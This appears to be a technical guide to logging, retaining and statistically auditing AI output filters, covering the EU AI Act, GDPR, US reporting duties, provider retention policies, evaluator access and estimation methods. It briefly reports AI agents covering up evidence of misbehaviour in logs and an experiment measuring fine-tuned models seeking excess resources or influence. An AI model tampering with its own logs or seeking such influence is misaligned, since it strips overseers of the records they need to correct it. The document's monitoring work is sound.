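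If the change was unauthorised, the deployer should restore the original destination, confirm that records are arriving there again and treat anything sent elsewhere as exposed. Elastic advises letting only a small set of administrators run the two commands.

The rule does not detect someone deleting stored records. Write-once storage, which blocks deletions until a set date, can prevent this. The date has to match the retention period, or the deployer will be unable to delete personal text when it should. The rule also does not detect when a software release breaks the deployer's own logger, but comparing log entries with requests each day would reveal the fault.

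AI agents may also interfere with logs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in an October 2026 entry in its *Updates* that monitoring tools need the same protection as security-critical systems because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. An agent should not have permission to change or delete the log of its own actions.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging only for "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot is usually not classified as high-risk.

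| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | None stated |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |

Under the Act, a provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. A company that sells a recruitment chatbot under its own brand is therefore a provider, even if it rents the underlying model. The employer that uses the chatbot is a deployer.

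None of these provisions expressly requires keeping raw outputs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* calls for recording events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after the system goes on sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring. It doesn't mention raw outputs or filter decisions. The aai-institute guide to record-keeping notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The guide suggests drift detection, which checks for lasting changes in how a system behaves, as one way to do the monitoring.

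Article 12's detailed list of things to record applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The list includes the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly gives this list as the minimum for all high-risk systems.

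A provider could plausibly satisfy Article 12 by recording every filter decision without the blocked text. That would be harder to defend if the text was the only evidence of a dangerous fault. If the system does log raw outputs automatically, the six-month minimum may apply to them as well. The text of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu makes an exception where other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A provider that wants to delete the text after 30 days should get legal advice and record its reasons. The European Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, which may settle the question.

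The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 but postponed their application until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit Articles 12 and 19 for some regulated products if existing product law gives equivalent protection.

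One part of the amendment, which has applied since 2 December 2026, gives companies that offer image generators a reason to keep evidence. It bans systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general-purpose generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble gives output controls and content filters as examples of safeguards, and says that adequate ones demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the harm. The ban does not explicitly require logging, but a provider would find it hard to show that its safeguards meet this standard without a record of what its filter stopped and what it missed.

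### The unfinished logging standards

Two technical standards should eventually give providers more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard meant to connect that work to the AI Act. Neither was finished in June, when Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment.

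StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes an international standard that sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, and still lists it as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 for that standard. If those dates hold, providers will have about six months between publication and the first high-risk duties. A supplier that already advertises compliance with either standard can only be referring to a draft.

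Once the EU has formally adopted a standard for this purpose, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Following a draft does not create this presumption, though it may save work later.

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to these logs if they contain personal data and the deployer falls within the law's scope, whether or not the system is high-risk. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in force. The GDPR allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). It still covers records in which codes have replaced names if someone can link the codes back to people.

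The GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period, so a deployer has to choose one based on how it uses the text. If reviewers read each week's sample within two weeks, the deployer can easily justify keeping the text for 30 days, but not for two years. Possible future use is a poor reason to keep every conversation, especially if a sample would be enough to answer the same questions.

Conversations often reveal people's health, religion or sexual orientation, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. The July amendment to the AI Act lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias, under tight conditions that include deleting it afterwards. That permission covers only bias work, so a deployer that wants to study dangerous or abusive answers needs another legal basis for storing the data.

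People can also ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. In principle, that data can include a raw output that the filter withheld, so a deployer should decide in advance how to answer such requests. Someone may have to read the text before releasing it, because it could contain another person's details or instructions for causing harm.

### Child abuse images and court orders in the United States

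US federal law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it, and to preserve the reported material for a year. The definition covers photographs and video, including computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real child, but not written stories. Providers must also report apparent attempts to entice a child into sexual activity, and a text conversation can contain evidence of one.

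Providers have no general duty to search for this material, but once a reviewer finds it in a log of blocked images, the provider knows about it and has to report it. Keeping such images outside the reporting process can itself be a crime. A company that plans to log raw images should take legal advice first, and its system should move a suspected image straight to a restricted store, away from the ordinary review sample.

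These duties override some promises to delete data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that the company will not keep their prompts or answers after processing a request. A footnote makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting.

Courts can also suspend deletion. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in New York, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might have required it. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025, but the court later ordered the company to give the news organisations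 suing it a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations.

A deployer therefore needs a way to suspend deletion of the records an order covers, and to keep them separate so that the rest can expire on time. The case also shows that an opponent's lawyers may read logs made for safety research, so reviewers should write their notes with that in mind.

### What the model providers keep

When a deployer rents a model, "zero data retention" normally describes only the provider's records, not the deployer's own. Salesforce's *Trust Layer*, for example, lists zero-retention agreements with the model companies alongside an audit trail that Salesforce supplies to its customers. If the provider deletes everything immediately, a deployer that didn't save a raw output can't get it from the provider later.

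Anthropic moved away from zero retention in June 2026, then partly reversed the change. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the 30-day retention introduced with Claude Fable 5 covered all its most capable models on every platform that offered them. The change affected organisations with zero-retention agreements, but not people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

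The company's reason was that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts that each look harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) gives the example of a thief using a company's stolen access key, whose requests may each look ordinary. The article also notes that Anthropic did not explain why it needed 30 days in particular. A deployer studying its own blocked answers faces a similar problem, because it can miss a slow campaign by one user if it keeps logs only very briefly.

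Many regulated businesses accepted the argument but still couldn't use the models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

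Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reported in November that an early version of the new arrangement was reaching business customers. These customers still have to keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but on their own servers. Anthropic's automated systems periodically check the data and alert both the customer and Anthropic to any problem. Anthropic can't open the conversations, so the customer has to investigate any alert. For organisations without this arrangement, Anthropic describes a default retention period of at least 30 days, and longer during a safety investigation or where the law requires it.

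OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. The customer either stores the conversations itself or leaves them with OpenAI, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. OpenAI was still developing the second option at the time. Automated checks look for patterns across related conversations, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert.

| Provider and arrangement | Who holds the text | What the provider's staff can see |
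|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Retained text, for safety review |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, for 30 days | An alert without the text |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nobody at OpenAI after processing | No text, except images flagged as possible child abuse |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The category and severity of an alert |

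A provider that offers "zero retention" may still keep other data. Willing advises buyers to ask whether the provider keeps metadata, telemetry (technical measurements of use) or safety signals, and who controls the encryption keys. A deployer could also ask about blocked answers, since a provider might treat them differently from delivered ones.

### Who outside the company can inspect the logs

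In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic's staff may otherwise share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Because customer data is excluded, the agreement doesn't let METR read customers' blocked answers. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

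OpenAI's agreements, announced in November, cover four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the task. The list includes source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. It does not mention customers' conversations.

The individual terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower. METR will receive records from the system that monitors for misaligned behaviour, but only for one large training run. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will see monitoring systems and "flagged behaviors" during a four-month project. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models.

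OpenAI also limits how the assessors gather information. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

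Under the July amendment, the European Union's AI Office can inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises directly, examine their data and take copies. It can also order a company to keep any data needed to judge whether it has complied with the Act. A company that refuses an inspection risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

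## Measuring the gap between generated and delivered answers

The simplest measure of the gap is the *block rate*, the share of raw outputs that the output filter stops. It differs from the rate at which the model produces harmful answers, because it includes harmless answers that the filter stopped by mistake and leaves out harmful ones that it missed. When harmful answers are rare, mistaken blocks can outnumber correct ones. The two rates are easy to confuse. Microsoft, for example, describes the block-rate chart on its Azure dashboard as a way to understand trends in harmful requests.

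### Calculating the number of harmful outputs

A deployer can correct the block rate if it knows how often the filter makes each kind of mistake. The calculation uses four quantities:

- **b**, the block rate
- **p**, the *prevalence*, which is the share of all raw outputs that are harmful
- **Se**, the filter's *sensitivity*, which is the share of harmful outputs that it flags
- **FPR**, the *false positive rate*, which is the share of harmless outputs that it flags

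Assume that the filter blocks everything it flags. Correct blocks then make up p × Se of all outputs. Harmless outputs are the remaining 1 − p, so false blocks make up (1 − p) × FPR. Adding the two gives the block rate:

b = p × Se + (1 − p) × FPR

Multiplying out the last term turns this into b = FPR + p × (Se − FPR). Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by Se − FPR gives the prevalence:

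p = (b − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen introduced for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The paper shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers a week and the filter blocks 2,000 of them, so the blocked share, b, is 0.2%. The filter catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The prevalence of harmful answers is then (0.002 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.11%, which is about 1,112 answers a week.

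| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 1,001 | 111 | 1,112 |
| **Harmless** | 999 | 997,889 | 998,888 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter wrongly blocks only one harmless answer in a thousand, but half of its blocks are mistakes because there are about 900 harmless answers for every harmful one. Treating the block rate as the prevalence of harmful answers would overestimate their number by 80%.

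With a weaker filter, the block rate can be too low instead. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites. It removed about 3.4% of them, but 5.9% were toxic. The filter found only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were not toxic.

The keyword filter still classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly, because most comments were harmless and it left most of those alone. Accuracy is just as uninformative for the chatbot, because its filter is right 99.89% of the time and a filter that never blocks anything would be right just as often. A deployer comparing filters should therefore ask suppliers for each filter's sensitivity and false positive rate.

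### Why the estimate is fragile

A small error in the false positive rate can greatly change the result. The table holds the 2,000 blocks and 90% sensitivity constant and varies only the false positive rate. The numbers are rounded.

| False positive rate | Harmful answers | Correct blocks | Leaks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,668 | 1,501 | 167 | 499 |
| 0.10% | 1,112 | 1,001 | 111 | 999 |
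| 0.15% | 556 | 501 | 56 | 1,499 |
| 0.20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

If the true false-block rate is 0.15% instead of 0.10%, the estimated prevalence halves. At 0.20%, false blocks alone would account for every block. At 0.25%, the formula gives minus 557 harmful answers, which is impossible, so a filter with these error rates could not have produced this block rate. The deployer should then recheck the error rates, because replacing the negative number with zero would hide the problem.

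The filter's sensitivity mainly affects the estimated number of leaks. If the filter catches 80% of harmful answers instead of 90%, the estimate of correct blocks stays at about 1,001, but the estimate of leaks rises from 111 to 250.

A medical example shows how uncertain the result can be. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant people in East Africa, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Much of the uncertainty came from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people in another study, one of whom had tested positive.

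That calculation allowed for uncertainty in the test's error rates. People often leave this uncertainty out. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) pointed out this omission in surveys of COVID-19. Treating the error rates as exact makes the result look more precise than it is.

The error rates also have to apply to the deployer's own traffic. A supplier may find that its violence filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers in general conversation. The same filter could easily flag several times that share on a cookery site, where harmless answers often mention knives and carcasses.

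A deployer can use a rule from Pinterest, the image-sharing site, to judge roughly when false positives matter. Pinterest measures how often users see content that breaks its rules, using a language model to label the content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying the correction when the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the chatbot example, the filter's false positive rate is half of the block rate, which is well above that threshold.

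### Estimating the filter's error rates

A deployer can estimate both error rates by having people label samples of its own blocked and delivered answers. The blocked answers are easier to assess. Suppose reviewers label a random 400 of the week's 2,000 blocked answers and find that 200 are harmful. The deployer can then estimate that 1,000 blocks were correct and 1,000 were false, each with a margin of error of about 100.

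Suppose a sample of delivered answers then gives an estimate of 110 leaks. The calculation is:

- Harmful answers: 1,000 + 110 = 1,110
- Sensitivity: 1,000 / 1,110 = 90%
- False positive rate: 1,000 / 998,890 = 0.1%

The prevalence comes directly from the first line, without the Rogan-Gladen formula. Putting these error rates back into the formula would return the same 1,110, so it wouldn't be an independent check. The formula is useful in weeks when nobody labels a sample, as long as the filter's error rates have stayed the same.

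Testing the filter on a fixed set of answers known to be harmless takes far more labels than labelling blocked answers, and the result is less precise. With 10,000 harmless answers, the filter in the example would flag about ten. With so few flags, chance variation could put the weekly estimate of harmful answers between about 420 and 1,800, even if the deployer knows the filter's sensitivity exactly. Labelling 400 blocked answers gives the number of correct blocks to within about 10%.

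The error rates can also differ by harm category and language. A deployer with enough labels should calculate them separately, because an average could hide a filter that works well in English and badly in Thai.

### Finding the leaks

In the example, only 111 of the 998,000 delivered answers are leaks, so even a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one. About a third of such samples would contain none. A sample with no leaks is compatible with as many as 300 leaks in the week, but the deployer might conclude from it that the filter misses nothing.

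Wei and colleagues aimed for an estimate within 20% of the true value, with 95% probability. Reviewers would have to label about 460,000 randomly sampled answers every week to reach that precision here.

A better method is to sample more heavily where leaks are likely. The deployer sorts the delivered answers into bands by filter score, labels a random sample from each band and scales up each result to the size of its band. If the filter blocks everything that scores 0.60 or more, the results might look like this:

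| Filter score | Delivered answers | Labelled | Answers each one stands for | Leaks found | Estimated leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | 90,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Under 0.05 | 900,000 | 5,000 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 998,000 | 10,000 | | 21 | 110 |

Reviewers still label 10,000 answers but find 21 leaks instead of about one. The scaling step is essential because 21 leaks in 10,000 answers would otherwise suggest that about 2,100 of the week's delivered answers were harmful.

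The lowest band remains a weak point because finding no leaks in 5,000 answers is compatible with up to about 540 leaks in that band, several times the estimate for the whole week. These would be harmful answers that the filter scored as almost certainly safe, perhaps because they involve a new kind of misuse, so the deployer should never skip the band to save money. If four weeks of combined samples from this band contain no leaks, the upper limit falls to about 135 a week.

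Wei and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on comments their keyword filter let through, of which 4.1% were toxic. They used a separate classifier to sort the comments into bands, and the best arrangement needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They recommend putting equal numbers of items in each band, labeling a small pilot sample from each, and then labeling more items in the bands where the pilot results vary most. If leaks are as rare as in the chatbot example, equal-sized bands would probably be too coarse, because most leaks could fall in the top 1% of scores.

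A bad classifier makes this method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people still decide which answers are harmful, so the deployer can use almost any score. If the platform gives no scores for answers that passed, a second classifier can supply them. One option is OpenAI's moderation model, which is free according to the company's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). A second classifier is worth trying even when the filter's scores are available, since it may give high scores to harmful answers that the filter rated as safe.

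Pinterest uses a version without bands. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by its risk score, and the analysis then weights each item to cancel out this preference. Over a year of daily use, the share of violations in the samples was 6 to 11 times higher than in samples based on views alone. Pinterest fills in missing scores with a typical value and adds a small amount to every score, so no item has a zero chance of selection. Most chatbot answers have only one reader, so a deployer can usually leave out the number of views.

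Sampling can favour high scores too strongly. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but using its fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. With the fourth power, items with low scores appear so seldom that each one gets a very large weight, and a single violation among them can distort the estimate.

### Using an AI judge to label the samples

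Few deployers can pay people to read 10,000 answers a week. A language model can label them far more cheaply (Pinterest reports saving about 95% per thousand labels), but it makes mistakes. If the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, it will flag about ten harmless ones in a random sample of 10,000 delivered answers, along with perhaps one real leak. The deployer would then estimate roughly 1,100 leaks among all delivered answers instead of 111.

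People should therefore check every answer the judge flags, which is a small job, and a random sample of the answers it passes. Without that sample, the estimate will leave out the problems the judge missed. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and uses the results to track the model's errors.

Another approach is to correct the judge's measured rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate from answers that people have also labelled. The correction works badly if there are too few of these answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to detect when AI models recommended items that were not in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples of titles outside it, and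 three of the four corrected rates were below zero. They kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

The formula also becomes unstable if the judge can barely distinguish harmful from harmless answers, because it divides by Se − FPR, which is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers an alternative, PPI++, that avoids this division. It starts with the rate that people found in a small labelled set, then adjusts it using the difference between the judge's rates on the full sample and on that set. PPI++ needs new human labels for each model, whereas Rogan-Gladen lets a deployer reuse the judge's error rates for a new model, but only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both models' answers.

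### OpenAI's image system cards

The overall results in OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 hide large differences between kinds of prompt. The card, which OpenAI dated 8 September 2026, also gives results for Images 2.0, the earlier version. These are some of the figures, with the main version of the model, Sunburst, representing Images 2.5:

| Prompts | Version | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
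|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5 | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| | 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 2.5 | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| | 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 2.5 | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| | 2.0 | 82.7% | 16.9% | 0.36% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.5 | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| | 2.0 | 87.8% | 9.8% | 2.45% |

The system relies on its filters most when prompts are sexual. About one sexual prompt in ten led to a safe picture, and the filters stopped almost all the others. If the filters had failed completely, up to 89.6% of sexual prompts could have produced an unsafe picture, instead of 0.52%. For prompts about wrongdoing, that maximum is 13.1%.

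Prompts about wrongdoing needed a block much less often than sexual prompts, but someone who saw only the delivered pictures would think the opposite, because unsafe pictures were more than five times as common for wrongdoing as for sexual content. Among prompts that did not lead to a safe picture, the filters stopped 99% of the sexual ones but only 78% of those about wrongdoing.

These percentages can overstate the filters' true sensitivity for two reasons. The blocked group can include false blocks, and OpenAI also counts prompts that its system stopped before the generator had made a picture, some of which might have led to harmless pictures. In the chatbot example, the same calculation divides all 2,000 blocks by the sum of blocks and leaks, which gives 95% for a filter that really catches 90%.

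The April card for Images 2.0 separates the stages more clearly, because OpenAI let the generator make every picture and then worked out which bad ones each check would have caught. Of the 685 bad pictures from instant mode, the prompt check would have caught 529 and the picture check would have caught 598. Many pictures failed both checks, so together they would have caught 658.

In live use, the input filter checks prompts first, so the generator would never have made most of those pictures. Only 156 bad ones would have reached the output filter, which would have caught 129 of them (83%), compared with 87% of all 685. A deployer's log of live traffic would show the lower figure because the input filter has already removed many of the easier cases. To learn how the output filter performs on its own, the deployer has to run a test like OpenAI's.

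Neither card includes a count of false blocks, so readers can't calculate a false positive rate or use the Rogan-Gladen formula. This also makes the change from Images 2.0 to 2.5 hard to interpret. The share of safe pictures rose and the share of blocks fell, perhaps because the new model made fewer bad pictures, or because the filters stopped fewer harmless ones.

Both of those changes were statistically significant, but the fall in unsafe pictures shown, from 1.64% to 1.09%, was not. OpenAI tested for significance using the prompts on which the two versions' outcomes differed. The card makes 60 such comparisons without adjusting for their number. About three would look significant by chance alone, and 12 did, but none of those 12 were for unsafe pictures shown.

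Some categories are also very small. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which case the fall from 2.07% to 0.52% is a drop from four unsafe pictures to one.

Comparing figures from different cards is even riskier. In April, OpenAI reported that in both instant and thinking mode, under 0.9% of Images 2.0's test pictures were unsafe and undetected. The September card lists 1.64% for the same model. The difference may come from the prompts, the grading or the filters, so it is safest to compare models within the same card.

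The same caution applies to Images 2.6, released in November, whose card appears on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. According to Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), a news report in Arabic, OpenAI used 3,077 difficult prompts. Unsafe pictures got past the filters for 1.72% of them with Sunburst and 2.14% with Flare, the faster version. These rates are higher than the September figures of 1.09% and 1.41% for the two versions of Images 2.5, but OpenAI said the overall differences between 2.5 and 2.6 were not statistically significant.

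All three cards use hostile prompts, so their percentages are not estimates of what ordinary users receive. A deployer can use such a test to compare models and filters, but needs samples of its own traffic to estimate prevalence. Images 2.6 can also make short animations, so samples of its output should include whole animations. Arab48 reports OpenAI's warning that an animation's movement or frame order can break the rules even when every frame is acceptable, so a reviewer who saw only still frames would miss some leaks.

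## Telling a change in the model from a change in its users or its filter

The block rate alone doesn't show why it changed. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers a week and its filter usually blocks 2,000 of them (0.20%), but one week it blocks 3,000. The model may have started to write twice as many harmful answers. But the block rate would rise just as much if the model had stayed the same and an update had doubled the filter's false positive rate.

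| Situation | Harmful answers | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Blocks | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting week | 1,112 | 90% | 0.1% | 2,000 (0.20%) | 111 |
| Harmful answers double | 2,225 | 90% | 0.1% | 3,000 (0.30%) | 222 |
| False positive rate doubles | 1,112 | 90% | 0.2% | 2,999 (0.30%) | 111 |
| Harmful answers double and sensitivity falls | 2,225 | 50% | 0.1% | 2,110 (0.21%) | 1,112 |

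The last row is the most dangerous case because the block rate hardly moves. The model writes twice as many harmful answers as before, the filter catches only half of them, and users receive ten times as many.

Users can also change the block rate. A trick for getting forbidden answers may spread online, or a new group of customers may ask about different subjects. The deployer can cause a similar change by loosening the input filter, which lets more risky requests reach the model.

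Several causes often change at once, because companies tend to release a new model and new safeguards together. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for its previous models. The company deliberately chose strict settings and accepted that they would obstruct some harmless work, so the tenfold increase is not evidence that the model itself is ten times as harmful.

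### Three comparisons that separate the causes

The block rate depends on the requests, the model and the filter. A deployer can find out which of them changed by holding the other two constant.

The deployer tests the filter by running the new version on stored raw outputs that the old version has already scored. The text is identical, so any difference comes from the filter. In the example, a new filter with twice the false positive rate would block about 3,000 of the starting week's answers instead of 2,000, and one whose sensitivity had fallen to 50% would block about 1,555.

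Rescoring requires the stored text, not just the old filter's flags. If only the threshold changed, stored scores are enough, because the deployer can count how many old answers scored above the new value. A deployer that deletes text after 30 days has to finish rescoring within that time, ideally before the new filter goes live. The stored sample must include delivered answers, because any additional answers that a stricter filter would block will be among those the old filter let through.

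A provider may update a rented filter without announcing it. To detect this, the deployer can send the same few hundred stored outputs through the filter every day and check whether the scores have changed.

To test for a change in users, the deployer sorts the requests from both periods into groups with the same classifier, then calculates the rate of harmful answers within each group. The groups might be subjects, languages or, as here, levels of risk:

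| Requests | Number, week 1 | Harmful answers, week 1 | Number, week 2 | Harmful answers, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 21,000 | 2,100 (10%) |
| Other | 990,000 | 112 (0.01%) | 979,000 | 111 (0.01%) |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 1,112 | 1,000,000 | 2,211 |

Harmful answers almost doubled, but the model gave them at the same rate as before within each group. The increase came from the larger number of risky requests. If the model had become worse, the rate would have risen in at least one group.

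Broad groups can still mislead, because if users learn a more effective trick, the rate for risky requests will rise even though the model hasn't changed. The deployer should also count requests before and after the input filter, or it may mistake a change in that filter for a change in what people ask.

The deployer can test for a change in the model with a *replay*. It sends the same stored prompts to the old and new versions, with the same system prompt and settings, and scores all the answers with one frozen version of the filter. Because answers vary from run to run, it sends each prompt several times. If the provider is about to withdraw the old model, the deployer should collect that model's answers first. A deployer that rents its filter may be unable to freeze it, but can instead score the answers with an open classifier that it stores itself.

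The results for the different causes would look roughly like this:

| Cause | Same prompts, new model, frozen filter | Mix of requests | Old answers, new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes more harmful answers | More flags | Little change | No change |
| Users make more risky requests | No change | More risky requests | No change |
| New filter flags more harmless answers | No change | No change | More flags |
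| Model writes more harmful answers and new filter misses more | More flags | Little change | Fewer flags |

All of these comparisons can overlook a kind of harm that both versions of the filter miss, so people still have to label samples of delivered answers. Flags alone can be misleading. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments and compared its results on older public comments with its results on comments from 2017. The share it labelled toxic fell by only 0.1 percentage points, but the share of all comments that were toxic and missed rose by 1.2 points, to 7.7%.

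The classifier still caught about 85% of toxic comments, the researchers' target, so the later sample may have contained more of them. Even so, someone who watched only the number of flags would have seen no sign of the additional misses. The comments were written by people, and a filter for AI answers could behave differently.

### Choosing prompts for a replay

The number of prompts needed depends mostly on how often they lead to harmful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent replies from each model. By the same formula, a replay of ordinary prompts from the chatbot example would need about 21,000 replies from each model to detect a doubling from 0.11% to 0.22%. With risky prompts that produce harmful answers 10% of the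 time, detecting a doubling to 20% would take about 200 replies from each model.

A replay set should therefore consist largely of risky prompts, with some ordinary ones to catch any new faults elsewhere. Replies to many rewordings of one prompt provide less information than the same number of independent replies. In Kaplan's data, answers to reworded versions of a question were similar enough to make some comparisons up to three times as variable as they would have been with independent answers.

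Kaplan's experiments also show why the settings matter. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, by training them further on answers to 6,000 medical questions, and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Each version then answered the same set of questions. One group of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed. Another language model judged the replies.

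Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this feature on and off. The figures below are percentage-point drops in the share of acceptable answers, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in acceptable answers, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 12.1 |
| Fall in acceptable answers, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 42.9 |
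| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 54% |

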